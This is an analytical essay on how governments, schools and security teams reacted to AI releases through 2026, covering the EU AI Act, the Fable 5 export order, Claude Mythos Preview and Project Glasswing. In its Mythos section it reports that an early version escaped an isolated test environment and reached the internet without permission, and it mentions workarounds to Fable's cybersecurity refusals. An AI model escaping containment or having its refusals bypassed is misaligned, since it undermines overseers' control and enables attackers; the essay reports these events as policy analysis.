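The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, long before ChatGPT. The proposed rules depended on what a system was for, such as sorting job applications. That approach fitted badly with models that have many uses, and national governments began drafting provisions for general-purpose AI later that year. They adopted their version of the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, so they must have written it without ChatGPT in mind.

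The European Parliament went further the following spring and added duties for companies that develop foundation models. The final law, which negotiators agreed in December 2023, requires developers to document their general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models, normally those that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train, must also assess and reduce serious risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.

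There is some evidence that releases influenced the Parliament. In March 2023, eight days after GPT-4 came out, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No laboratory stopped, but in April twelve members of the Parliament who were working on the AI Act responded with their own letter. They wrote that AI was advancing faster than policymakers had expected, promised rules for very powerful models and called for an international summit. The release of GPT-4 prompted the open letter, which in turn prompted a promise that the Parliament largely kept. ChatGPT and GPT-4 therefore probably strengthened the rules for general-purpose models, although the idea of such rules predated both releases.

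A second letter, in May, said in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Altman and Amodei both signed it. These warnings came from companies as much as from users reacting to the releases, and they might have had some effect without a public product. But researchers had published similar warnings for years with little political result, so the product probably helped people take them seriously.

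Britain reacted fastest. In April 2023 it announced a £100 million taskforce on foundation models, and in June it announced the world's first AI safety summit. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI's risks. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and the United States founded its own institute at about the same time. Governments had committed money and staff less than a year after ChatGPT's release, which would be difficult to explain without the launches of the previous winter.

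The institutes took longer to start testing frontier models, which was their main job. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues noted that companies had not given the British institute access to models before release, reportedly in part because they found it difficult to deal with institutes in several countries. The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-release test, of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in November 2024. That was two years after ChatGPT's release, but the institutes could then go on to test each new model, so part of the delay would not recur.

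The United States relied mostly on an executive order, issued by President Biden in October 2023, that required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. California's governor vetoed an ambitious safety bill in 2024, then signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. New York and Illinois followed with their own transparency laws. Amodei writes that Anthropic helped to pass all three state laws. They passed through years of lobbying by people who were already worried about AI, and the public's experience with chatbots gave these advocates a more receptive audience.

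Most of these measures regulate developers, so they don't count as adaptation as Bernardi and colleagues use the term. Safety tests and reports give people the information they need to adapt, but laws such as SB 53 don't themselves repair infrastructure such as power grids.

### The June order on Claude Fable 5

In 2026 the American government reacted to a release within days. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. It restricted access to Mythos, the more capable model, because of its hacking abilities. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real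 time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

The immediate cause seems to have been a flaw in Fable's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic had trained or configured the model to refuse certain cybersecurity tasks, and the government was concerned about a possible way around those refusals. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, wrote that officials had reportedly found ways around them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said other companies' public models had the same capability. It also said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

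The government never published the order or its reasons, so other motives are possible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some people suspected the administration of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. On the available evidence, officials acted on a test of the safeguards, and there is no sign that an attack using Fable or complaints from its users prompted them. The public release still mattered, because a flaw in the safeguards is much more urgent once anyone can sign up and exploit it.

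The Associated Press, in *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), called the government's order the most significant American step so far to restrict access to advanced models. The order did little to prepare society for dangerous AI, since it kept a model from its users for 18 days without fixing any software. About 100 security experts signed a letter saying it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Zhipu launched its GLM-5.2 model and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American AI. Its shares rose by 33 per cent.

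### AI in the midterm elections

AI became a campaign issue in the American midterm elections of November 2026. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots.

These complaints have different origins. Concern about children comes from public use, and from cases in which chatbots harmed young users. Fear for jobs comes partly from companies' predictions, including Amodei's. And a voter who has never tried AI can object to a data centre because of the building site or the electricity bill. Companies built those data centres with the investment that followed ChatGPT and its successors. So some voters became concerned because of the race itself, which isn't how defenders of release expect society to learn. Amodei thinks hostility to data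 centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties. If so, new rules on electricity prices could satisfy voters without addressing those anxieties or the risks that worry safety researchers.

Neither party won a clear mandate on AI in the election. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent of respondents trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis by the news site Transformer, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, though President Trump would have to sign it. Federal politicians had a strong reason to act, but four years after ChatGPT's release they had not yet passed a general law on frontier AI.

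### Schools and software security

ChatGPT affected schools almost at once because students could use it for homework. New York City blocked it on school networks and devices in January 2023 and lifted the ban in May, after GPT-4 came out. Training teachers took longer. In surveys by RAND, an American research organization, 23 per cent of school districts had trained teachers to use AI by autumn 2023, and 48 per cent had by autumn 2024. The 2024 share was 67 per cent among low-poverty districts and 39 per cent among high-poverty districts.

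| Response | Time since ChatGPT | Some leading models released in between |
|---|---|---|
| New York lifts its school ban | 5½ months | GPT-4 |
| 23% of districts have trained teachers | about 11 months | GPT-4 |
| 48% of districts have trained teachers | about 23 months | GPT-4, Claude 3, o1 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models apply | 32 months | GPT-4, Claude 3, o1, R1 |
| California enacts SB 53 | 34 months | GPT-4, Claude 3, o1, R1, GPT-5 |

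*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a July 2024 paper by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, describes one of the best tests of how chatbots affect learning. It involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam taken without it. Other students used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and avoided giving the answers. They did 127 per cent better in practice, and the harm on the exam largely disappeared.

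In this case researchers identified a harm, tried a remedy and measured the effect, which is the full cycle that Bernardi and colleagues describe. They couldn't have done it without access to the model. The cycle took 16 months from GPT-4's release, and by then students had newer models, but the lesson about hints probably applies to those too. Schools can fall several models behind and still learn something useful, as long as the new models don't change the problem. An AI agent that completes an entire online course, for example, presents quite a different problem from a chatbot that answers homework questions.

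Security teams work much faster. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of their critical flaws once a fix was available. That is shorter than the gap between most model generations, but it is still too slow, because the same report found that the median time before attackers began exploiting such flaws on a large scale was five days. Security teams need to patch flaws before attackers exploit them, so AI that writes working attacks more quickly would make the 55 days more dangerous even if no company released another model for years.

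Bernardi and colleagues mention that DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws had spread. DARPA announced its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. In the final, two years later, the teams' automated systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in widely used software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. DARPA had held a similar contest in 2016, so the idea predated ChatGPT, but the new systems relied on language models that companies had developed since then.

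Defenders also need models that will help them. During the analysis of a break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, American companies' closed models refused to examine the attacker's code, according to The Next Web. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did the analysis instead, reviewing more than 17,000 actions. This supports giving access to defenders, but not necessarily to everyone, because a model that only approved security teams could use would have served just as well.

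### Lobbying and the race with China

The money that releases attract also pays for opposition to regulation. Mistral, a French AI company founded in April 2023, raised €105 million within weeks, an amount hard to imagine for such a young company before ChatGPT. That autumn it argued against binding rules for foundation models in the AI Act, and France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves instead. The rules survived in a weaker form. In the United States, investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a campaign group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI laws.

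Industry lobbying has delayed and weakened AI rules, but it hasn't reliably prevented them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, one of the industry's main requests. The AI boom also funds campaigns for regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards, and Amodei promises substantial funding to support the laws he proposes. Transformer's analysis found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the midterms and the pro-safety groups did well.

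Officials have also moved to withdraw or delay existing rules. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw a Biden-era rule on AI exports, saying that it would have stifled American innovation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The rules for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had helped to strengthen, had already come into force, although the high-risk rules were an older part of the law.

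Politicians often justify such decisions by pointing to competitors. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. In the poll the article covers, however, about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

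A release can alert officials to a danger and also give them a reason to ignore it. ChatGPT mostly alerted them. In Washington, R1 mostly gave them a reason to ignore the danger, because officials took a Chinese company's success as grounds for removing obstacles for American companies. Whether a launch leads to regulation seems to depend a good deal on who launched the model.

### Amodei on slow policy

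In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that legislation moves far too slowly for AI. Congress can take several years to pass a law, long enough for AI to go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He was glad that policymakers became more willing to act in 2026, but thought their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

He doesn't think governments should have passed strict laws earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules could easily have missed the worst dangers. He has seen this at Anthropic. When the company set a rigid list of safety requirements in advance, the least important ones could take up nearly all of its effort, while serious risks were missing from the list. That is why Anthropic supported transparency laws first. Now that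 the risks are visible, he wants rules similar to those for aircraft, with independent tests of the largest models for four kinds of danger and a government power to block models that fail.

Amodei has an interest in rules that his company could meet more easily than a smaller competitor could, but the timeline since ChatGPT mostly supports him. His argument also implies a limit on what public releases can achieve, because officials who wait to see a capability before they legislate will act several models too late. He credits Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users, with changing policymakers' minds, rather than a public release.

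The Fable order is a partial exception to his complaint about speed. The Commerce Department acted three days after the launch because it already had the power to do so, most likely under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which predates ChatGPT. But Congress designed that power for exports, and a ban based on users' nationality is a strange remedy for a flaw in a model's safeguards. Amodei's proposal would give officials a more suitable power in advance, limited to the four dangers and with protection against arbitrary decisions. They could then respond to a test result within days, whether or not the model had been released.

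## Informing the public about a model without releasing it

Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had a dangerous new capability, but it gave the model to about 50 organizations and never offered it to the general public. This makes Mythos the best available test of the claim, made by defenders of release, that nothing informs society as well as a product people can use. Amodei credited the model with changing policymakers' minds about AI in 2026.

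### Four alternatives to release

A company that does not release a model can still publish its test results. It can give the model to defenders, meaning security firms and organizations that maintain important software. It can also brief governments in confidence, or let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its staff.

| | What the public learns | What people can do with it | What rivals gain |
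|---|---|---|---|
| Published test results | What the company tested and chose to report | Plan, and ask better questions | Proof that the capability exists, and a score to beat |
| Restricted release to defenders | Little, until the defenders publish what they found | Chosen organizations repair their systems | Leaks, and the model itself if a rival is among the defenders |
| Confidential briefing | Nothing, unless someone talks | Officials warn whomever they choose | Almost nothing |
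| Evaluators inside the company | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish | Check the company's claims | Very little |
| Public release | What the model does in people's own work | Adapt, or misuse it | The model, and evidence of demand |

ChatGPT alarmed Google because it had millions of eager customers. None of the four alternatives shows rivals that kind of demand, so a company that uses them should provoke a milder reaction. But they also don't let ordinary people find out how a model affects their own jobs. That matters less for software flaws, because a company can contact the fairly small number of organizations that maintain the software everyone else relies on, but it can't contact every teacher whose homework assignments a new model will make pointless. The Turkish study that found a remedy for chatbots' harm to learning also needed a working chatbot in a classroom.

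Evaluators inside a company can notice things that a published report misses, because developers keep improving a model after they have tested it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before, and pointed out that capabilities can jump without a new release. By November 2026 Anthropic had given "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). How much the public learns from these evaluators depends on what they may publish without Anthropic's consent.

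### Claude Mythos Preview

News of Mythos got out before Anthropic was ready, when a draft blog post leaked through a badly configured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The draft warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and published a 244-page system card the same day, even though, as *The Deferral Trap* notes, it wasn't planning a public launch. During internal tests, the model had found thousands of unknown software flaws, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades. The Next Web reports that an early version also escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and emailed the supervising researcher to announce its success.

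Mythos is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking skill to its general skill with code. A model that understands complex software well enough to modify it can also find its security flaws. So other developers were likely to reach the same capability just by making their models better at programming.

Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in free use. In June it invited about 150 more organizations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

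Restricted release does not necessarily keep a model away from competitors. The list includes Google, one of Anthropic's main rivals in AI. Leaving Google out would have made little sense because it maintains software that billions of people use.

### What the defenders fixed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an Anthropic update from 22 May, reports that after about a month most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software, for a total of more than ten thousand. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

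Anthropic also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. Progress there was much slower:

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Mythos's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

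The number reported includes some flaws that nobody had checked first, because some maintainers asked for the reports immediately. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic added that it had probably missed some patches, and that developers were still early in the 90 days they customarily get to fix a flaw before its finder makes it public.

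By September the figures were not much better. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, examined Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has reported. Anthropic had 26,153 findings of all severities by then, and the ledger listed 202 (0.8 per cent) as fixed. But most of the findings had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 9 per cent of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn.

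People who found flaws in their own code, as at Mozilla, fixed them quickly. Elsewhere, too few people were available to check reports and write patches. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have sent more reports to the same tired volunteers and helped attackers find the same flaws. Some new users would have written patches too, but probably not enough to make up for the added work and risk.

Organizations did much of the work with a weaker model that was already on sale. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code, though Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were. It also says that Glasswing spurred many organizations outside the project to examine their software with models they could already buy. The announcement alerted them to the risk, and they could start addressing it with older public models.

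### How banks and governments reacted

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). They wanted to make sure banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes the meeting as a private briefing for the heads of five banks whose failure could endanger the financial system.

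The briefing stayed private for two days. By Thursday, sources had told Reuters about it, and White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed it on television (Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026).

Regulators in other countries followed within days. The Bank of England planned to discuss Mythos with banks, the Treasury and Britain's cybersecurity agency, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026). Finance ministers and central bankers had expected to spend the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank on the conflict in the Middle East, but worry about Mythos dominated their discussions, The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026) reported. In May Anthropic prepared to brief the Financial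 Stability Board, which brings together the G20's financial authorities. The board's chair, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey, had requested the briefing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*.

In early June, President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government new AI models 30 days before general release. The order divided the testing among several security agencies, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The order came a week before the public could use any version of Mythos.

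The response to Mythos is the best evidence against the claim that officials need a public product before they will act. Ministers and central bankers reacted within days to a capability that most of them could not try. Britain, the quickest government to respond to ChatGPT, took about five months to announce its taskforce.

The comparison is not entirely fair, for two reasons. Mythos threatened something that regulators already had the staff and powers to protect, whereas ChatGPT raised a vague mix of worries that no department was responsible for. Officials had also lived with chatbots for more than three years by 2026. The same 244 pages might have seemed like science fiction to them in 2022, so earlier public releases may have made this announcement believable.

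It is also hard to tell which method prompted officials to act, because Anthropic used several at once. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with the American government before the announcement, and believes the bank meeting grew out of those talks. Yet the meeting took place on the day the news became public. A confidential briefing lets officials prepare quietly, but it also lets them wait without the embarrassment that waiting would bring after a public announcement.

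Most of this was attention, which is only the first step of adaptation. Banks still have to repair their software after the meetings, and many of the banks that received warnings had no access to the model.

### Whether the announcement fed the race

OpenAI responded a week later, on 14 April, by unveiling GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its latest main model trained for defensive security work, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026). The model refused fewer requests than the ordinary version. OpenAI planned to offer it to thousands of vetted defenders, far more than Anthropic had given access to Mythos. The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* described this as a race with Mythos.

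OpenAI may have chosen the launch date in response to Anthropic's announcement, but it had started its programme for vetted security users in February, two months before that announcement (Willison, 2026). It also described the new model as preparation for more capable ones due over the next few months. OpenAI had adapted an existing model, so the episode resembles Bard more than a new training run. The announcement may have led OpenAI to release a product sooner, but it did not bring forward any new capability.

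The two companies also competed for government users. In April OpenAI briefed American officials and began briefing the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance to get them vetted and signed up for its model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was testing Mythos, although the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This competition can help society adapt, because each company wants more defenders to use its tools, but it also gives each a reason to admit users more freely than the other.

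OpenAI was also close behind on capability. AISI measures hacking skill on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks with no active defenders, where the attacker starts inside the network. The later version of Mythos Preview completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first range in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference on the first range could easily be luck. By September OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, which it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Anthropic's lead therefore lasted five months at most.

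A rival that catches up within five months was almost certainly working on the problem already. Competitors learned from the announcement that better programming skill brings hacking skill, but they would have discovered this in their own tests. The announcement may have influenced investors more than competitors. On 1 June, less than two months later, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Nobody can say how much Mythos contributed to that valuation, but a company that raises money because of an unreleased model can spend it on developing the next one, just as it could after a popular launch.

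### Toner's adaptation buffer

Project Glasswing closely resembles a policy that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, proposed a year earlier in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She starts from two trends in cost. Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming computer in a couple of years.

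A government can keep track of the most advanced models because only a few companies can afford to build them. But if it wants to keep terrorists from ever using a model that can attack a power grid, it must watch more and more people as the necessary hardware gets cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb takes less and less uranium, until anyone with a large garden is a suspect.

Toner instead proposes using the *adaptation buffer*, the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. During that time, people know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare. Some preparations use the new model, as Glasswing did. Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from an attack.

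There are two ways to lengthen the buffer: companies can delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier. Suppose a model first shows a dangerous skill in January and goes on sale in July. If the company says nothing before the launch, society has no time to prepare. An announcement in January would give it six months, and a good forecast the previous October would give it nine.

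On this view, announcing a capability has nearly the opposite effect of releasing it, because the announcement lets defenders start using the buffer and the release ends it. Keeping the capability secret wastes the time before the announcement. An early announcement could also shorten the buffer by spurring rivals, but it would do net harm only if it brought their models forward by more time than it gave defenders. OpenAI's reaction to Mythos doesn't suggest an effect anywhere near that large.

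The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* reaches a similar conclusion, because restricting access relies on a single barrier while resilience spreads defences across society. Toner is less confident that the buffer will be long enough. Several new dangers could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people, because societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

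The buffer for Mythos was short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. The most dangerous skills remained out of public reach if those safeguards worked. American officials feared that users could get around them, and ordered Anthropic to restrict the model three days after its release. If the officials were right, defenders had had nine weeks to prepare. The software industry takes about that long on average to repair a known flaw across its systems, so even a flaw that Mythos found on the first day might still have been unrepaired on some of them.

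### The Oracle's Gambit

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, July 2026) analyzes how long such a head start should last, using a game with three players. A laboratory moves first and decides when others get its new model. A defender then tries to patch flaws in software while an attacker tries to exploit them. The laboratory can release the model to both at once, withhold it from both, or give it to the defender alone for *W* weeks before releasing it to everyone.

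The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then install the patch gradually, and full coverage takes another nine weeks. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write a working exploit, or study a shipped patch to learn what it repairs. Each attempt at a step takes a week and succeeds with a probability *k* that depends on the player's AI model, so the step takes 1/*k* weeks on average.

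With Mythos Preview, the study puts the attacker's chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 a week and of writing an exploit at 0.26, so a working exploit takes 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about seven weeks. The same sum for other models and for the defender gives these averages for a single flaw, leaving out the attacker's option of studying a patch:

| | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
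| Both use GPT-4o (2024) | week 39 | week 35 |
| Both use Claude Opus 4.6 | week 12 | week 13 |
| Both use Mythos Preview | week 7 | week 10 |
| Defender uses Mythos, attacker uses Opus 4.6 | week 12 | week 10 |

Better models speed up both attackers and defenders, but Mythos improved most at writing exploits, and defenders have steps that attackers can skip. On these figures, defenders would have shipped a fix before attackers had a working exploit with GPT-4o, but not with Mythos. Giving defenders early access puts them ahead again.

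The study's main finding is that the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' models and hardly at all on how good the models are. The study counts one week of attacks on completely unpatched software as a loss of 1. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos, the defender's total loss falls only from 13.8 to 13.2, while attacks become more frequent. If the defender has Mythos and the attacker stays with Opus 4.6, the loss falls to about 9.5.

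The laboratory weighs this benefit against what it would lose by delaying its launch. For Mythos, with two flaws to repair, its best choice is an early-access window of 24 weeks, which reduces the defender's loss by about 3.5 compared with immediate release. With only one flaw, the best window has a median of 12 weeks and is between 9 and 15 weeks in four-fifths of the simulations. Early access for defenders was the best choice in 95 per cent of those simulations, and in 80 to 87 per cent for the three earlier generations of models.

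The ranges leave out a good deal of uncertainty. Landolt and colleagues had the language model GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the probabilities of success from published test results. The ranges reflect only the disagreement among these simulated experts. Landolt and colleagues also assumed the cost of delay, choosing it from the values for which the answer isn't obvious, and a higher cost shortens the window. The 24-week figure has no range. Since going from one flaw to two doubles the window, it is unclear what the method would recommend for the thousands of flaws that Mythos found.

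The finding that defenders should have some head start is more reliable than the estimate of how long it should be. Nine weeks would be at the bottom of the range for one flaw and far below the recommendation for two. The game may also overstate the benefit of early access, because its single defender gets the model immediately, whereas most of the world's defenders were outside Project Glasswing. It leaves out competing laboratories too. If a rival will release a similar model in week 10, the first company can't provide a 24-week window.

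### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

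Some news reports merged the release pause with the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Johnson, for instance, describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. The training delay concerns a model that didn't exist yet, while the release pause concerns finished or nearly finished models and lasts until the classifiers improve, with no set end date. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with the release pause. Models already on sale, including Claude Fable 5.2 from early November, remained available.

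*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, raising $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Investors may have liked the caution, or may have concluded that a model too dangerous to sell must be very good. Nolan also mentions rumours from the previous weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also explain the rise. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it shows that restraint doesn't always frighten shareholders, even though that fear is often the excuse for avoiding it.

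Amodei hopes that such steps will encourage other companies to do the same. There was little sign of that in the first few days. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, observed that OpenAI and Google had kept updating their models frequently. OpenAI published its call for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay, but it wanted other laboratories to accept those limits too.

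The two companies' roles were different in the summer. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI adopted new safety practices in August after finding that Astra might pose critical hacking risks, while Anthropic said its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Each company has slowed down over concerns about its own models, but neither has yet slowed down because the other did.

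The public also learned much less from the pause than from the April announcement. In April, Anthropic named the model, published a long account of what it could do and gave defenders access. Amodei didn't name a model in his statement about the pause. In Toner's terms, the pause may lengthen the buffer, but outsiders can't make much use of the extra time unless they know what to prepare for.

### Objections to relying on the developer

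Someone who buys access to a model can check its maker's claims, but readers of a system card mostly can't. The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he also found something suspicious in Anthropic's data and objected that the company withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

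Anthropic has a decent reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them. But that doesn't explain errors in its totals. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious. AISI's tests and Mozilla's patches show that Mythos was a real advance, so Schneier goes too far. But without such outside checks, the public would have had only Anthropic's rather inflated account.

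A restricted release also favours those who are given access. In May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) described European banks' lack of access as a problem of sovereignty. In July, large British banks still had no date for access, and the few banks in Britain that had it were mainly branches of American ones, according to a report carried by Euronext. By then the American government was restricting who could use the model, so Anthropic was no longer the only one deciding. A bank that can scan its systems with Mythos is safer than a competitor that can't, and attackers will target the competitor. Public release would remove this unfairness, but it would also give attackers the model. Giving more defenders access is the better remedy, and OpenAI's plan to vet thousands suggests that it is feasible, though each addition makes a leak more likely.

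Warnings can also serve as advertising. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for an industry-wide slowdown within days of filing to go public. Calling a model too dangerous to sell flatters the company that built it, and the jump in Anthropic's shares in November fits the suspicion that the warning served as advertising. The warning was still largely true, but a company gets the publicity whether or not its warning is true, so its warnings are weak evidence until someone independent confirms them.

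Finally, a company keeps using a model that it withholds from the public. By late May Anthropic had been scanning open-source software with Mythos for months, and a model that good at programming is just as useful for building its successor. Two exceptions are the limit on employees' use that Amodei disclosed in November and the 14 days Anthropic waits before applying a new frontier model to capabilities research.

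Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race toward superintelligence by doing so itself, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this. If he is right, keeping a model from the public does little to address the main cause of the race, because competitors respond to what they think Anthropic is building as well as to what it sells. Temporarily restricting access to a model helps defenders only if they can repair their systems before the company uses that model to produce the next one.
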